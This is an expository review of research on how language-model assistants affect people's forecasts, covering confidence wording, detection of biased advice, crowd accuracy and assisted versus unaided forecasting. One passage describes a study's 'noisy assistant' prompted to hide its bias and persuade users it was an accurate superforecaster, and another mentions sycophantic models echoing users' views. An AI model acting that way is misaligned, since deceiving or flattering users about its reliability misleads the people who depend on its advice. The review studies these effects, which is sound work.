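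With the models' ordinary explanations, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher rating from people about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained information about which answers were doubtful that the explanations didn't convey.

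The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers when the models sounded surer. Longer explanations also raised confidence, though they didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots' replies, refers to research in which citations similarly increased trust, even when they gave weak support.

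To see whether matching a model's wording to its confidence would help, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing ratings, so nobody used an assistant that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

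Better wording didn't lead people to choose more correct answers. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so even when they had reason to doubt the model, they had no better answer. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Lack of knowledge may matter less in forecasting. A forecaster who learns that a 90% estimate is unreliable can lower it to 70% without knowing anything else, and if the true probability is 70%, their expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

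These results probably differ from those of Sun and colleagues because people saw a different kind of confidence. Sun and colleagues displayed the percentage that the model had written, which was nearly always high. The matched wording was based on an internal probability that varied much more with whether the answer was right. Displaying confidence seems useful only if it's reasonably accurate, and a percentage that the model writes down often isn't. Asking the model separately for its confidence in its facts and in its reasoning helps a little. When Sun and colleagues multiplied these two numbers for GPT-4o, its overconfidence on the full set of questions fell from 30 points to 24.

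General warnings, which don't help people decide which answers to doubt, look less promising. In an experiment on health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that warnings about the risks of language models lowered people's trust in them. But people's confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on the models stayed high and didn't differ significantly from that of people who saw no warning.

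### Forecasts of real events

The closest evidence from a real forecast is an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), participants saw a recent chart of the chip maker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast what the price would be a month later. Some then discussed the question with one another, while others consulted ChatGPT. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and that their forecasts became less accurate than before. Participants who talked to their peers made more cautious and more accurate forecasts afterward.

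The experiment compared people who used ChatGPT with people who talked to colleagues, so we can't tell how ChatGPT users would have compared with people who simply thought again. It also covered only one share over one month, and calibration can only be assessed over many outcomes. If the price had risen sharply, the same optimism would have looked like good judgment.

There is some reason to expect this kind of error from a model, though. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* that language models give too much weight to recent trends when they forecast share returns. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and the ranges around them were too narrow, so the true return fell outside them too often. An executive who consults such a model after seeing a steeply rising chart may well end up with a higher forecast and more confidence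 in it.

The main experiment offers little evidence on this question because Schoenegger and colleagues collected no ranges or confidence ratings with the six forecasts. If the noisy assistant made people too sure of their forecasts, the published results would look the same.

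## Do people notice when an assistant is biased or wrong?

Many people don't notice that an assistant is biased, and noticing may not protect them. About 60% of users in an experiment with politically slanted chatbots recognised the slant, but the researchers found no sign that recognising it made them harder to influence. Most users of a biased writing tool in another experiment thought it was balanced, and warning them about the bias didn't reduce its effect. These experiments used opinions and essays, and the most detailed study of how people respond to right and wrong advice used medical exam questions. The main experiment, by Schoenegger and colleagues, used real forecasts, but they report no measure of whether people noticed anything wrong with the noisy assistant.

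### Saying so and acting on it

To find out whether people notice that an assistant is biased or wrong, researchers can ask them whether it is biased, or check whether they follow its bad advice less than its good advice. The two tests can give different results. Someone may suspect a slant and still accept the assistant's figures because they have no better source. Someone else may reject an absurd figure without forming any opinion of the assistant.

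Suppose 70 of every 100 pieces of an assistant's advice are correct, and people follow 80% of the correct advice and 70% of the wrong advice. They then follow 56 correct pieces and 21 wrong ones, so about 73% of the advice they follow is correct, only slightly more than the 70% they would get by choosing at random.

Psychologists often separate the ability to tell good advice from bad from the general willingness to follow advice. They convert each percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, and subtract:

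*d′* = *z*(0.80) − *z*(0.70) = 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32

A score of zero means people can't tell correct advice from wrong advice. With a score of 0.32, a person shown one correct and one wrong piece of advice would pick the correct one about 59% of the time. A more trusting person, who follows 90% of correct advice and 83% of wrong advice, has the same score because they are no better or worse at telling the two apart.

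These percentages can also make people look better at detecting wrong advice than they are. A person who answers 70% of two-option questions correctly and ignores the assistant will still agree with 70% of its correct advice and only 30% of its wrong advice. To rule this out, researchers need to know what people thought before they saw the advice.

Asking people whether an assistant is biased also requires a comparison with a neutral assistant. If 60% of users call a slanted assistant biased, that is much stronger evidence that they noticed the slant if 10% say the same of a neutral one than if 50% do. People also seem to judge fairness partly by whether they agree. According to The Transmitter, people in experiments with sycophantic models, which flatter users or agree with them, often described the models as "objective" or "fair" even when the models only echoed the users' own views. Many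 people may not be looking for bias. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites a finding that people see chatbots as less biased than human sources and less intent on persuading them.

### The noisy assistant's disguise

The noisy assistant's prompt told it to hide its bias, to present every forecast as the best one possible, and to "try to convince people you are actually a superforecaster" with an accurate record. If a user asked whether the assistant was reliable, it may well have falsely said yes.

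At the end of the study, Schoenegger and colleagues asked participants how they had used the assistant and invited general feedback. They don't report the answers, which may have included complaints about extreme forecasts. The study also has no forecasts made before participants consulted the assistant, so it can't show whether they followed bad advice less than good advice. The noisy assistant's users did badly on the questions where it was furthest off, but they could have either fully trusted a poor forecast or partly trusted a much worse one.

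Before running the study, the researchers suggested that weaker forecasters might be less able to spot a model's failings, while people who knew the task could use the model selectively. If so, the more skilled half of the participants should have gained more from the noisy assistant. The two halves gained about equally, but this evidence is indirect, and the skill test was too crude to show much about whether skilled forecasters can detect a bad assistant.

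### Right and wrong analyses of exam questions

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, recruited 162 people through Prolific who said they had medical training or clinical experience. Participants first answered about six multiple-choice questions each from the US medical licensing exam and stated their confidence. They then read an analysis written in advance by one of eight language models and could change their answer.

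Accuracy rose from 45.7% before the analysis to 57.5% after it. The models themselves were right 65% of the time, so people gained from the advice but would have gained more by simply copying it. How they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right:

| Change of answer | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People who began wrong and switched to the right answer | 36.4% | 17.4% |
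| People who began right and switched to a wrong answer | 5.6% | 10.3% |

People who began with a wrong answer were about twice as likely to correct it when the model was right. Even then, nearly two-thirds did not reach the right answer. People who began with the right answer were also about twice as likely to abandon it when the model was wrong, but only about thirty answers in the study went from right to wrong, so chance could explain that difference.

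The most useful cases to compare are those in which the person and the model must have disagreed. People switched to the right answer 36.4% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, but switched to a wrong answer only 10.3% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong. This difference may mean that people are fairly good at detecting the model's errors, or it may arise because people who are right usually have better reasons for their answer and may resist any argument against it, good or bad. Comparing people who began equally confident would help to separate the two explanations. Cheng and colleagues collected confidence ratings but don't report this comparison.

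The results for individual models are less encouraging, because poor accuracy didn't reliably make people more cautious. People changed 30.0% of their answers after reading analyses from Gemini-2.5-Pro, which was right 93.4% of the time, and 30.9% after reading those from a small open model that was right only half the time. Two other small models of similar accuracy prompted fewer changes, 18% and 19%, so people did show some sensitivity to quality.

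People can also yield to a biased system even when they can see the evidence themselves. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people looked at twelve faces and judged whether they were more happy or more sad. They changed their answer 32.7% of the time when a biased algorithm disagreed with them and 0.3% of the time when it agreed, so almost none of the switching came from second thoughts alone.

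Cheng and colleagues also asked people why they had changed their answers. In 58.9% of the explanations the researchers could classify, people had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source. Others had focused on a particular phrase or a possible harm. One participant had chosen the right answer for a patient with earwax because the patient could hear well, but changed it because they read in the analysis that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

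The researchers classify deference as "authority bias", which seems too harsh. The models were right much more often than the participants, so deferring to them was often sensible. Participants also gave their reasons after learning the correct answer, and people who have just learned they were wrong may want to blame the AI.

"Rhetorical misalignment" in the study's title refers to a model presenting information, even accurate information, in a way that leads people to worse decisions. The experiment with people can't isolate this effect, because the models' analyses differed in content as well as wording. To hold the facts constant, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to play both a rational decision-maker and one prone to common biases. The two disagreed on 1.1% of questions when GPT-5.1 worded the facts and on 16.0% when one of the small models did. These decision-makers were only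 simulated, but if real people respond similarly, checking an assistant's facts won't be enough to reveal the problem.

### Slanted chatbots

In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked people whether their assistant was biased. They assigned 299 American Democrats and Republicans to chat with a version of GPT-3.5-turbo that had hidden instructions to respond as a radical left Democrat, a radical right Republican or a neutral American. The participants did not know until the end that a model might be biased.

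Participants gave their opinions on two obscure political issues before and after discussing them with the model. One issue was covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. Participants also played a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services, and could revise their budget after getting the model's advice.

The slanted models changed many people's choices, including those of people from the opposite party. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6.

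Afterwards, 64% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans with a slanted model reportedly recognised that it was biased. The head counts given with these percentages don't match them, since the researchers list 100 Republicans as having recognised the bias, but only about 100 Republicans would have had a slanted model. In their discussion they put the overall figure at about 60%. They counted recognition only among people with a slanted model, so the figure may include some who would have called any chatbot biased.

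Recognising the bias didn't significantly reduce its effect on opinions or budgets, but Fisher and colleagues caution that they may have had too few participants to find a difference. Their analysis may also have hidden one. They scored changes of opinion as negative if people became more liberal and positive if they became more conservative. According to their methods section, they added a single term for whether people had recognised the bias. If recognition weakened the influence of both the liberal and conservative models, it would raise the scores of people who used the liberal model and lower those of people who used the conservative one, so the effects would largely cancel out in a single term.

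The researchers are more hopeful about general knowledge of AI, but the evidence is thin. They asked participants whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. They appear to have run twelve tests, covering two issues and four budget areas for each party. Greater knowledge was significant at the usual 5% level in one test, for Democrats on the conservative issue, and at the looser 10% level in two more. Chance alone would produce about one result at the 10% level. If they again used a single term, the clearest result shows only that more knowledgeable Democrats ended up more liberal whichever model they had, not that they resisted bias.

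Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between the slanted and neutral models in their use of techniques such as repetition and appeals to authority, so style offered users few clues. The models' answers differed in which considerations they emphasised. The conservative model's answers, for example, focused more on security. Each point can sound reasonable by itself, so users have to notice what is missing from the answers.

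A forecasting assistant that mentions only the evidence for its forecast, as the noisy prompt required, poses the same difficulty.

### Writing assistants

Bias may be even harder to notice when an assistant only suggests how to finish a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and more likely to say afterwards that they held the view it favoured.

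In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) describes two newer experiments by some of the same researchers, with a total of 2,582 participants. In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools while GPT-3.5 suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's than those of people who wrote alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. The effect was smaller in another group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing.

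In the other experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks in advance, then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who wrote with an assistant again moved toward its position, while those without one didn't move. Most users called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most completely rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them.

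The phrase "reasonable and balanced" combines two judgments, and an argument can be reasonable but one-sided, so the answer doesn't prove that people missed the slant. Their denial of any influence is stronger evidence that they didn't notice the assistant's effect, because the comparison groups show that it changed opinions on average.

### Warnings and other remedies

In the second of these experiments, the researchers also warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they started writing and told others about it immediately afterwards. According to Dolan, neither measure reduced the shift in opinion. Scientific American says the advance warning was about misinformation. If so, it may have led people to look for false statements rather than one-sidedness. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, suggests that warnings might need to appear next to the biased suggestions.

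A warning can also have too broad an effect. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) examined conversations about people's misconceptions. Participants who were led to see the model as politically biased rated it about 0.3 standard deviations less persuasive, and their trust in AI chatbots in general fell by about 0.1. When a model is correcting a misconception, people who resist it keep the misconception, so the added suspicion can make them less accurate.

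In forecasting, this kind of general suspicion would make people give less weight to good and bad advice alike. Suppose a warning lowers the weight of advice from 0.5 to 0.3. Someone who starts with the right figure and gets advice that is 100 too high will be off by 30 instead of 50. But someone who starts 200 too high and gets perfect advice will be off by 140 instead of 100. The warning helps overall only if the assistant is bad enough, or if people can tell when to apply it.

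Showing people an assistant's track record, which should help them decide how much to trust it, made little difference in Kovach and colleagues' experiment with photographs. But the record gave only the AI's overall accuracy, so people couldn't use it to tell which recommendations were wrong.

Asking people for their own forecast before they see the advice gives them something to compare it with. The medical study can't show whether this helps, because everyone answered first. Neither can the investor experiments described earlier, which did involve forecasts of a real event. Those investors also made their own forecasts first, and about half of the adviser's error still carried over into their final forecasts. More might have carried over if they hadn't.

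None of the tests of warnings or displayed accuracy described here used forecasts of future events.

### Why a bad forecast is hard to recognise

People can't fully check a forecast until the outcome is known, unlike an exam answer, which they can look up. In the main experiment, participants submitted all six forecasts weeks before they could learn from the first outcome.

Even when the outcome arrives, a single miss says little about a probability. Suppose one assistant is well calibrated and another is overconfident, so that events the second one calls 80% likely happen only 60% of the time. A user who thinks they are equally likely to have either assistant sees one of these events fail to happen. This occurs 20% of the time with the good assistant and 40% of the time with the overconfident one, so the chance that they have the overconfident one rises to

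0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%

That is a reason for suspicion, but there is still a one-in-three chance that the assistant is fine. If the event had happened, the chance that the assistant is overconfident would have fallen only to 43%.

The user needs about 35 such forecasts with known outcomes to catch the overconfident assistant four times out of five while wrongly accusing a good one no more than once in twenty. If the overconfident assistant's events happen 70% of the time instead of 60%, the user needs more than 100 forecasts, which would take more than two years at one a week. These figures also assume that the events are unrelated. If one surprise, such as a war or a market crash, can make many forecasts miss at once, the user needs even more.

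Testing the assistant on past events would be quicker, but its training text might include the outcomes. The events would have to be more recent than that text, and the assistant would have to be unable to look up what happened.

Forecasts of quantities can be easier to judge, because today's value is often a useful check. With the exchange rate at about 90 rubles to the dollar, a forecast of 150 for the end of the following month should look suspicious to anyone who looks up the current rate. Schoenegger and colleagues mention no rule against looking it up. But currencies do sometimes collapse, so an unusual forecast isn't necessarily a bad one, and a user could take the noisy assistant's confident argument for an extreme figure as a sign that it had information they lacked.

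## Does a shared assistant make a crowd's forecasts worse?

An assistant can make people more accurate individually and still make their crowd forecast (the average or median of everyone's answers) less accurate. This happens when people whose different errors used to cancel out all take the same error from the assistant. The arithmetic is clear, but there's little evidence on how often this happens with real forecasts. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent harm to crowd accuracy in the main experiment, but their test could easily have missed it. A study of the forecasting site Metaculus found that leading language models make similar errors, but found no clear sign that those errors had reached the site's crowd forecasts.

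### What averaging can and can't remove

Suppose *n* people forecast the same quantity. Their errors have a variance of *s*², and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average combines *n* variances of *s*² with *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*², all divided by *n*², which simplifies to

error variance of the average = *s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding people shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. For a crowd of 100:

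| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average | Independent forecasters who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01*s*² | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.11*s*² | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.21*s*² | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.51*s*² | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.80*s*² | 1.2 |

*Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) shows this limit in real statistical forecasts of COVID-19 cases in the United States. Combining the forecasts produced a 34% improvement, whereas combining unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors would have produced a 97% improvement.

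Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. In the earlier exchange-rate example, the assistant's figure is 63 rubles too high and people give it a weight of 0.55. If people have almost no idea of the rate, so that their own guesses have a standard deviation of 80 rubles, the assistant lowers an individual's typical error from 80 rubles to 50. But it raises the typical error of the average of 100 people's forecasts from 8 rubles to about 35, because averaging cancels most of their independent errors but none of the error they all took from the assistant.

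For the average of a crowd to improve, the assistant's bias *b* has to satisfy

*b* < σ × √((2 − *w*)/*w*) / √*n*

which is the earlier condition for individuals divided by √*n*. A crowd of 100 can therefore tolerate only a tenth of the bias that an individual can.

This example makes the assistant look especially harmful because it assumes that people's own errors are independent. A shared assistant does less harm when people already tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.2, the unaided average would typically be off by about 36 rubles and the assisted one by about 38, so the assistant would do hardly any harm.

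*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) rearranges the earlier split of squared error into bias and variance. The squared error of a crowd's average forecast equals the individuals' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the variance of their forecasts. In the earlier five-person example, the crowd's average got worse because diversity fell by more than individual error did. If diversity had fallen by less than individual error, the crowd's average would have improved, as *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) points out. So a narrower spread of forecasts doesn't by itself show that an assistant has harmed the crowd.

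### The crowd test in the main experiment

Schoenegger and colleagues worried that an assistant would anchor many people on the same figure. Their third hypothesis was that both GPT-4-Turbo assistants would make the crowd forecast less accurate than the control assistant did. They tested this with the medians given earlier. By that measure, the noisy group did best when the Bitcoin question was included and worst when it was excluded. They call themselves "largely agnostic" about the overall effect, but reject the idea that assistance consistently harms crowd forecasts.

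I think even this modest conclusion is too strong, because the medians appear to be medians of individual errors, which can fall while the crowd's median forecast gets worse. Suppose the true value is 100 and five people forecast 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. Their median error is 10, but their median forecast is exactly right. If an assistant then moves all five forecasts to 108, the median error falls to 8, but the median forecast is now 8 too high.

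Measuring the median forecasts directly would still give only six crowd forecasts per group. The confidence intervals come from repeatedly resampling the participants, so they don't measure how much the result might change with different questions. The control group's members all used DaVinci-003 and could have picked up the same wrong background facts from it, so they weren't independent forecasters either.

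The researchers don't report how widely the forecasts were spread, but they do report the spread of the error scores, which was smaller in both GPT-4-Turbo groups than in the control group on all six questions. The assistants may have pulled people toward the same figures, or they may just have prevented wild guesses. We can't tell which from the error scores, because they don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low.

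The assistants' replies varied from one chat to another, which might have kept people's forecasts somewhat independent, but doesn't guarantee it. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that people who used ChatGPT for creative tasks often converged on the same ideas even when they worked separately.

The researchers could run a better test on the original forecasts by drawing random crowds of 10 or 50 people from each group and comparing the errors of the crowds' median forecasts. If shared errors were a problem, the assisted groups' advantage should shrink or reverse as the crowds got larger.

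### Would it help if people used different assistants?

*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) describes a simulation in which people judge the credibility of online information and can be swayed by one another's judgments. The crowd was right 85% of the time when everyone saw the same prediction from an AI that was itself right 85% of the time, and 99% of the time when each person saw an independent prediction from an equally accurate AI. The gain depends on the AI systems making independent errors, which commercial language models don't seem to make.

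In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging three such models is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro puts it at 1.3). Some outcomes may have been in the models' training text, but leaving out the 27% of questions that all three answered correctly with near certainty barely changed the correlation.

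The figure of 0.77 is less striking than it looks. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so two models' errors on a question share the same outcome, which raises the correlation even if the forecasts are unrelated. If two people picked random numbers between 40% and 60% for events that happen half the time, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.99. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but takes that range from earlier research. It would be fairer to calculate the correlation for human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

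A stronger sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated how likely events were, by an average of 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging the three models' answers would still give probabilities about 11 points too high on average.

Aitchison and colleagues, who work at a forecasting company, avoided the problem of shared outcomes by comparing the models' forecasts instead of their errors. On 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave very similar probabilities, while Grok 4 differed more. They then searched for the best team of five forecasts, using a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by about 1.7 points, although Grok 4 ranked only third by itself. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because other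 models could replace them. These differences are small and reported without confidence intervals. The models also seem to have used research gathered in advance, which could have made their forecasts more alike than those of assistants that do their own searches.

Models also share errors on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities. Thirty estimates from the same model were equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between the errors of two single estimates was 0.91 when they came from the same model and about 0.59 when they came from different models, so using different models reduced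 the shared error but left much of it.

### Did the Metaculus crowd move toward the models?

Spiro also looked for the models' influence on human forecasts. For each question, Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Spiro selected 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each one, he compared the last community prediction before 1 November with the first after 1 February 2023.

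The predictions had moved slightly toward the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20). But news had also arrived in the meantime, and it could have moved people toward the truth without any help from a model. To separate the two influences, Spiro fitted this equation:

change = −0.015 + 0.061 × (outcome − earlier prediction) + 0.023 × (models' forecast − earlier prediction)

Suppose the community prediction was 40%, the models' forecast is 70%, and the event later happens. In the equation, the community prediction rises 3.7 points toward the outcome and another 0.7 points toward the models' forecast. The second effect is too small to distinguish from zero (*p* = 0.36), so Spiro concludes that ordinary updating explains the movement.

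The study is observational, since nobody randomly assigned forecasters to use ChatGPT, and it could have missed a real effect. Spiro calculates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one he estimated. The 95% confidence interval for the models' influence, which is roughly a weight of advice averaged over the whole crowd, runs from −0.027 to 0.073. If people who consulted a model gave it a weight of 0.5, the top of the interval would mean that about one forecaster in seven consulted one. A median can also hide the influence of a minority like this.

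The timing is also a problem, because few people had built ChatGPT into their forecasting by February 2023, and those who had were using an older model than GPT-4o and the others in the study. The study's model forecasts are therefore only a stand-in for the advice people could have received. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, because their community predictions had a Brier score of 0.084 on the full set of questions, against 0.161 for the best of the three models.

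Spiro found no change in the variance of the community predictions either (*p* = 0.94). But this test appears to measure how much the predictions differed from one question to the next. If so, it doesn't show whether forecasters had begun to agree with one another on each question, which is what matters for the crowd.

In a separate analysis, Spiro sorted questions into five topics and compared the average human bias on each with the models' bias. The correlation was 0.87 on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch. On technology questions, for example, both humans and models were about 25 points too high. On questions that resolved afterwards, the correlation was −0.28. Bias transfer would raise the correlation rather than lower it, but the change could easily be chance (*p* = 0.92). The later period had only 60 questions, including six on health, and they were not the same questions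 as before.

Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from human writing. If that's right, a crowd that consults them may already share many of their errors, so consulting them would reduce its independence less. But the models would also give it little help in correcting those errors.

### A randomised test with medical scans

The most direct test would be to give a randomly chosen group of forecasters the same language model, then compare the spread of their forecasts and the accuracy of their crowd forecast with those of an unaided group. In *Tool and Trainer*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in medical diagnosis, asking 336 trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital to classify nodules on 30 lung scans as benign or malignant. The AI was a predictive system, not a language model, and was right on 25 of the scans.

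The table compares two groups of 84 people who had trained without AI. The researchers formed every possible committee of three within each group and took each committee's majority answer. They then calculated how accurate the committees would have been if their members' errors had been independent.

| | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
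| No AI | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Shared AI | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |

The shared AI helped committees more than individuals. It also reduced the gap between the committees' accuracy and what it would have been if their members' errors were independent, from 5.1 points to 2.3. This is probably because the trainees already made many of the same mistakes without AI. Trainees with AI raised far fewer false alarms but missed more cancers.

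The trainees also didn't copy the AI blindly. When it was wrong, they still gave the right answer about two-thirds of the time. If each member of a three-person committee has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 26% of the time, compared with 74% if each has a two-in-three chance. Forecasters may find it harder to overrule bad advice than the trainees, who could look at the scan for themselves.

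Other committees have relied more on a model's wrong answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes committees answering questions with known answers. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% with one form of AI assistance. Overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), because the committees did better with assistance when the model was right. This comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed.

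The few results from forecasts of real events are mixed. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026), small groups that discussed sports forecasts with AI agents did slightly better than human-only groups, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance (*p* = 0.050). Group members were already influencing one another, so they had less independence to lose than people who forecast separately.

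In a less encouraging example, executives made worse forecasts of Nvidia's share price after consulting ChatGPT. According to Çelebi, they raised their forecasts by an average of about $5, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2. Averaging the ChatGPT users' forecasts would not have removed any of that $5 increase.

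## Does an assisted forecaster beat an unaided one, or the model alone?

Nobody seems to have properly tested whether people forecast better with a current language model than with no AI. In the main experiment, the comparison group used a weak model instead of working unaided. The closest evidence comes from a US government competition in 2018 and 2019, before chatbots, in which seeing a statistical model's forecast made little difference to most people. There is more evidence on the model alone. By mid-2026 the best AI systems were roughly as accurate as superforecasters, so a person of ordinary skill who averages their own forecast with such a system's may well do worse than the system. Almost all of this evidence comes from forecasts of real events.

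### Charts and statistical forecasts

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to find out whether machines could improve on crowds of human forecasters. Participants predicted things like oil prices, interest rates and deaths in armed conflicts. One competing team showed them forecasts from ARIMA models, a standard statistical method that extends a series of past figures. These models gave probabilities without explanation, and nobody could ask them questions.

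*Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) describes the first trial, which began in March 2018. Some of the team's forecasters saw only the question, some also saw a chart of past figures, and some saw the question, the chart and the model's forecast. Across nearly 47,000 human forecasts, seeing a chart was associated with slightly better accuracy and seeing a model's forecast with slightly worse accuracy. Both effects were tiny compared with the differences between people and between questions.

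The groups weren't really comparable, though. When too few volunteers took part, the competition brought in paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, but none of them joined the group that saw only charts. The paid workers forecast worse than the volunteers. Even among volunteers alone, the groups differed on questions where nobody saw anything extra:

| What volunteers could see | Brier score, questions with no chart or model forecast | Brier score, questions with both |
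|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Chart | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Chart and model forecast | 0.38 | 0.32 |

These scores run from 0 to 2 because they add up the squared errors for every possible answer. Volunteers with charts beat the unaided volunteers by 0.05 both on questions that had a chart and on questions that didn't, so they were probably better forecasters to begin with. Volunteers with model forecasts did worse than the unaided ones by 0.07 on questions where they saw no aid and by 0.04 where they saw both aids. After allowing for the groups' difference in skill, charts had no effect, and the model forecasts may have helped a little.

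The second trial ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, randomly assigned 547 Mechanical Turk workers to see charts, charts with a model forecast, or an interactive version that let them adjust the model. The competition's evaluators used a different website to run an unaided group of 538 people from the same pool. The table gives scores rescaled so that each question has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better.

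| Group | Average | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Interactive model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

The unaided group had the best average and median scores. People with model forecasts did better only at the 25th percentile, which marks off the best quarter of scores, and Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. A wider spread of scores could also explain this result, because it makes the best scores better and the worst scores worse regardless of skill, and the group with charts and a model forecast had the widest spread. All the differences are about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Charts existed for only 177 of the questions, so the aided groups had no model forecast most of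 the time.

The team's best combined forecast scored 0.307, about 10% better than the unaided group's best at 0.340. The team pooled the unaided group's forecasts with its own, so it had about twice as many people. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 97% of the gain came from the extra people and a better pooling rule, and the rest from adding the machine forecasts directly. Some of the extra people had seen model forecasts, which may have helped. Within the team, the combined forecasts of people who could see model forecasts were 6% more accurate than those of people who couldn't, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

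A half-hour lesson on probability and when to trust a model seems to have helped more. People randomly assigned to the lesson were afterwards about half a standard deviation more accurate than those assigned to read popular articles on forecasting. Because the lesson covered both subjects, it's unclear whether people got better at using the model or just at forecasting.

### Language models and people with no AI

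No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned people to forecast with a current language model or without AI, then scored both groups on a range of real questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey of the field, cites two studies of people who forecast with AI: a preregistered study that matches the main experiment and a preliminary pilot that matches Ming's.

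In Ming's experiment, twelve teams of three forecast without AI and fourteen teams had one of four language models. They forecast live questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, and each person entered their own forecasts. Ming says she assigned the teams, but does not say she did so at random.

| Forecasts from | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
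| People with no AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly copied the model | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used it to check a guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's prices | | 0.035 |

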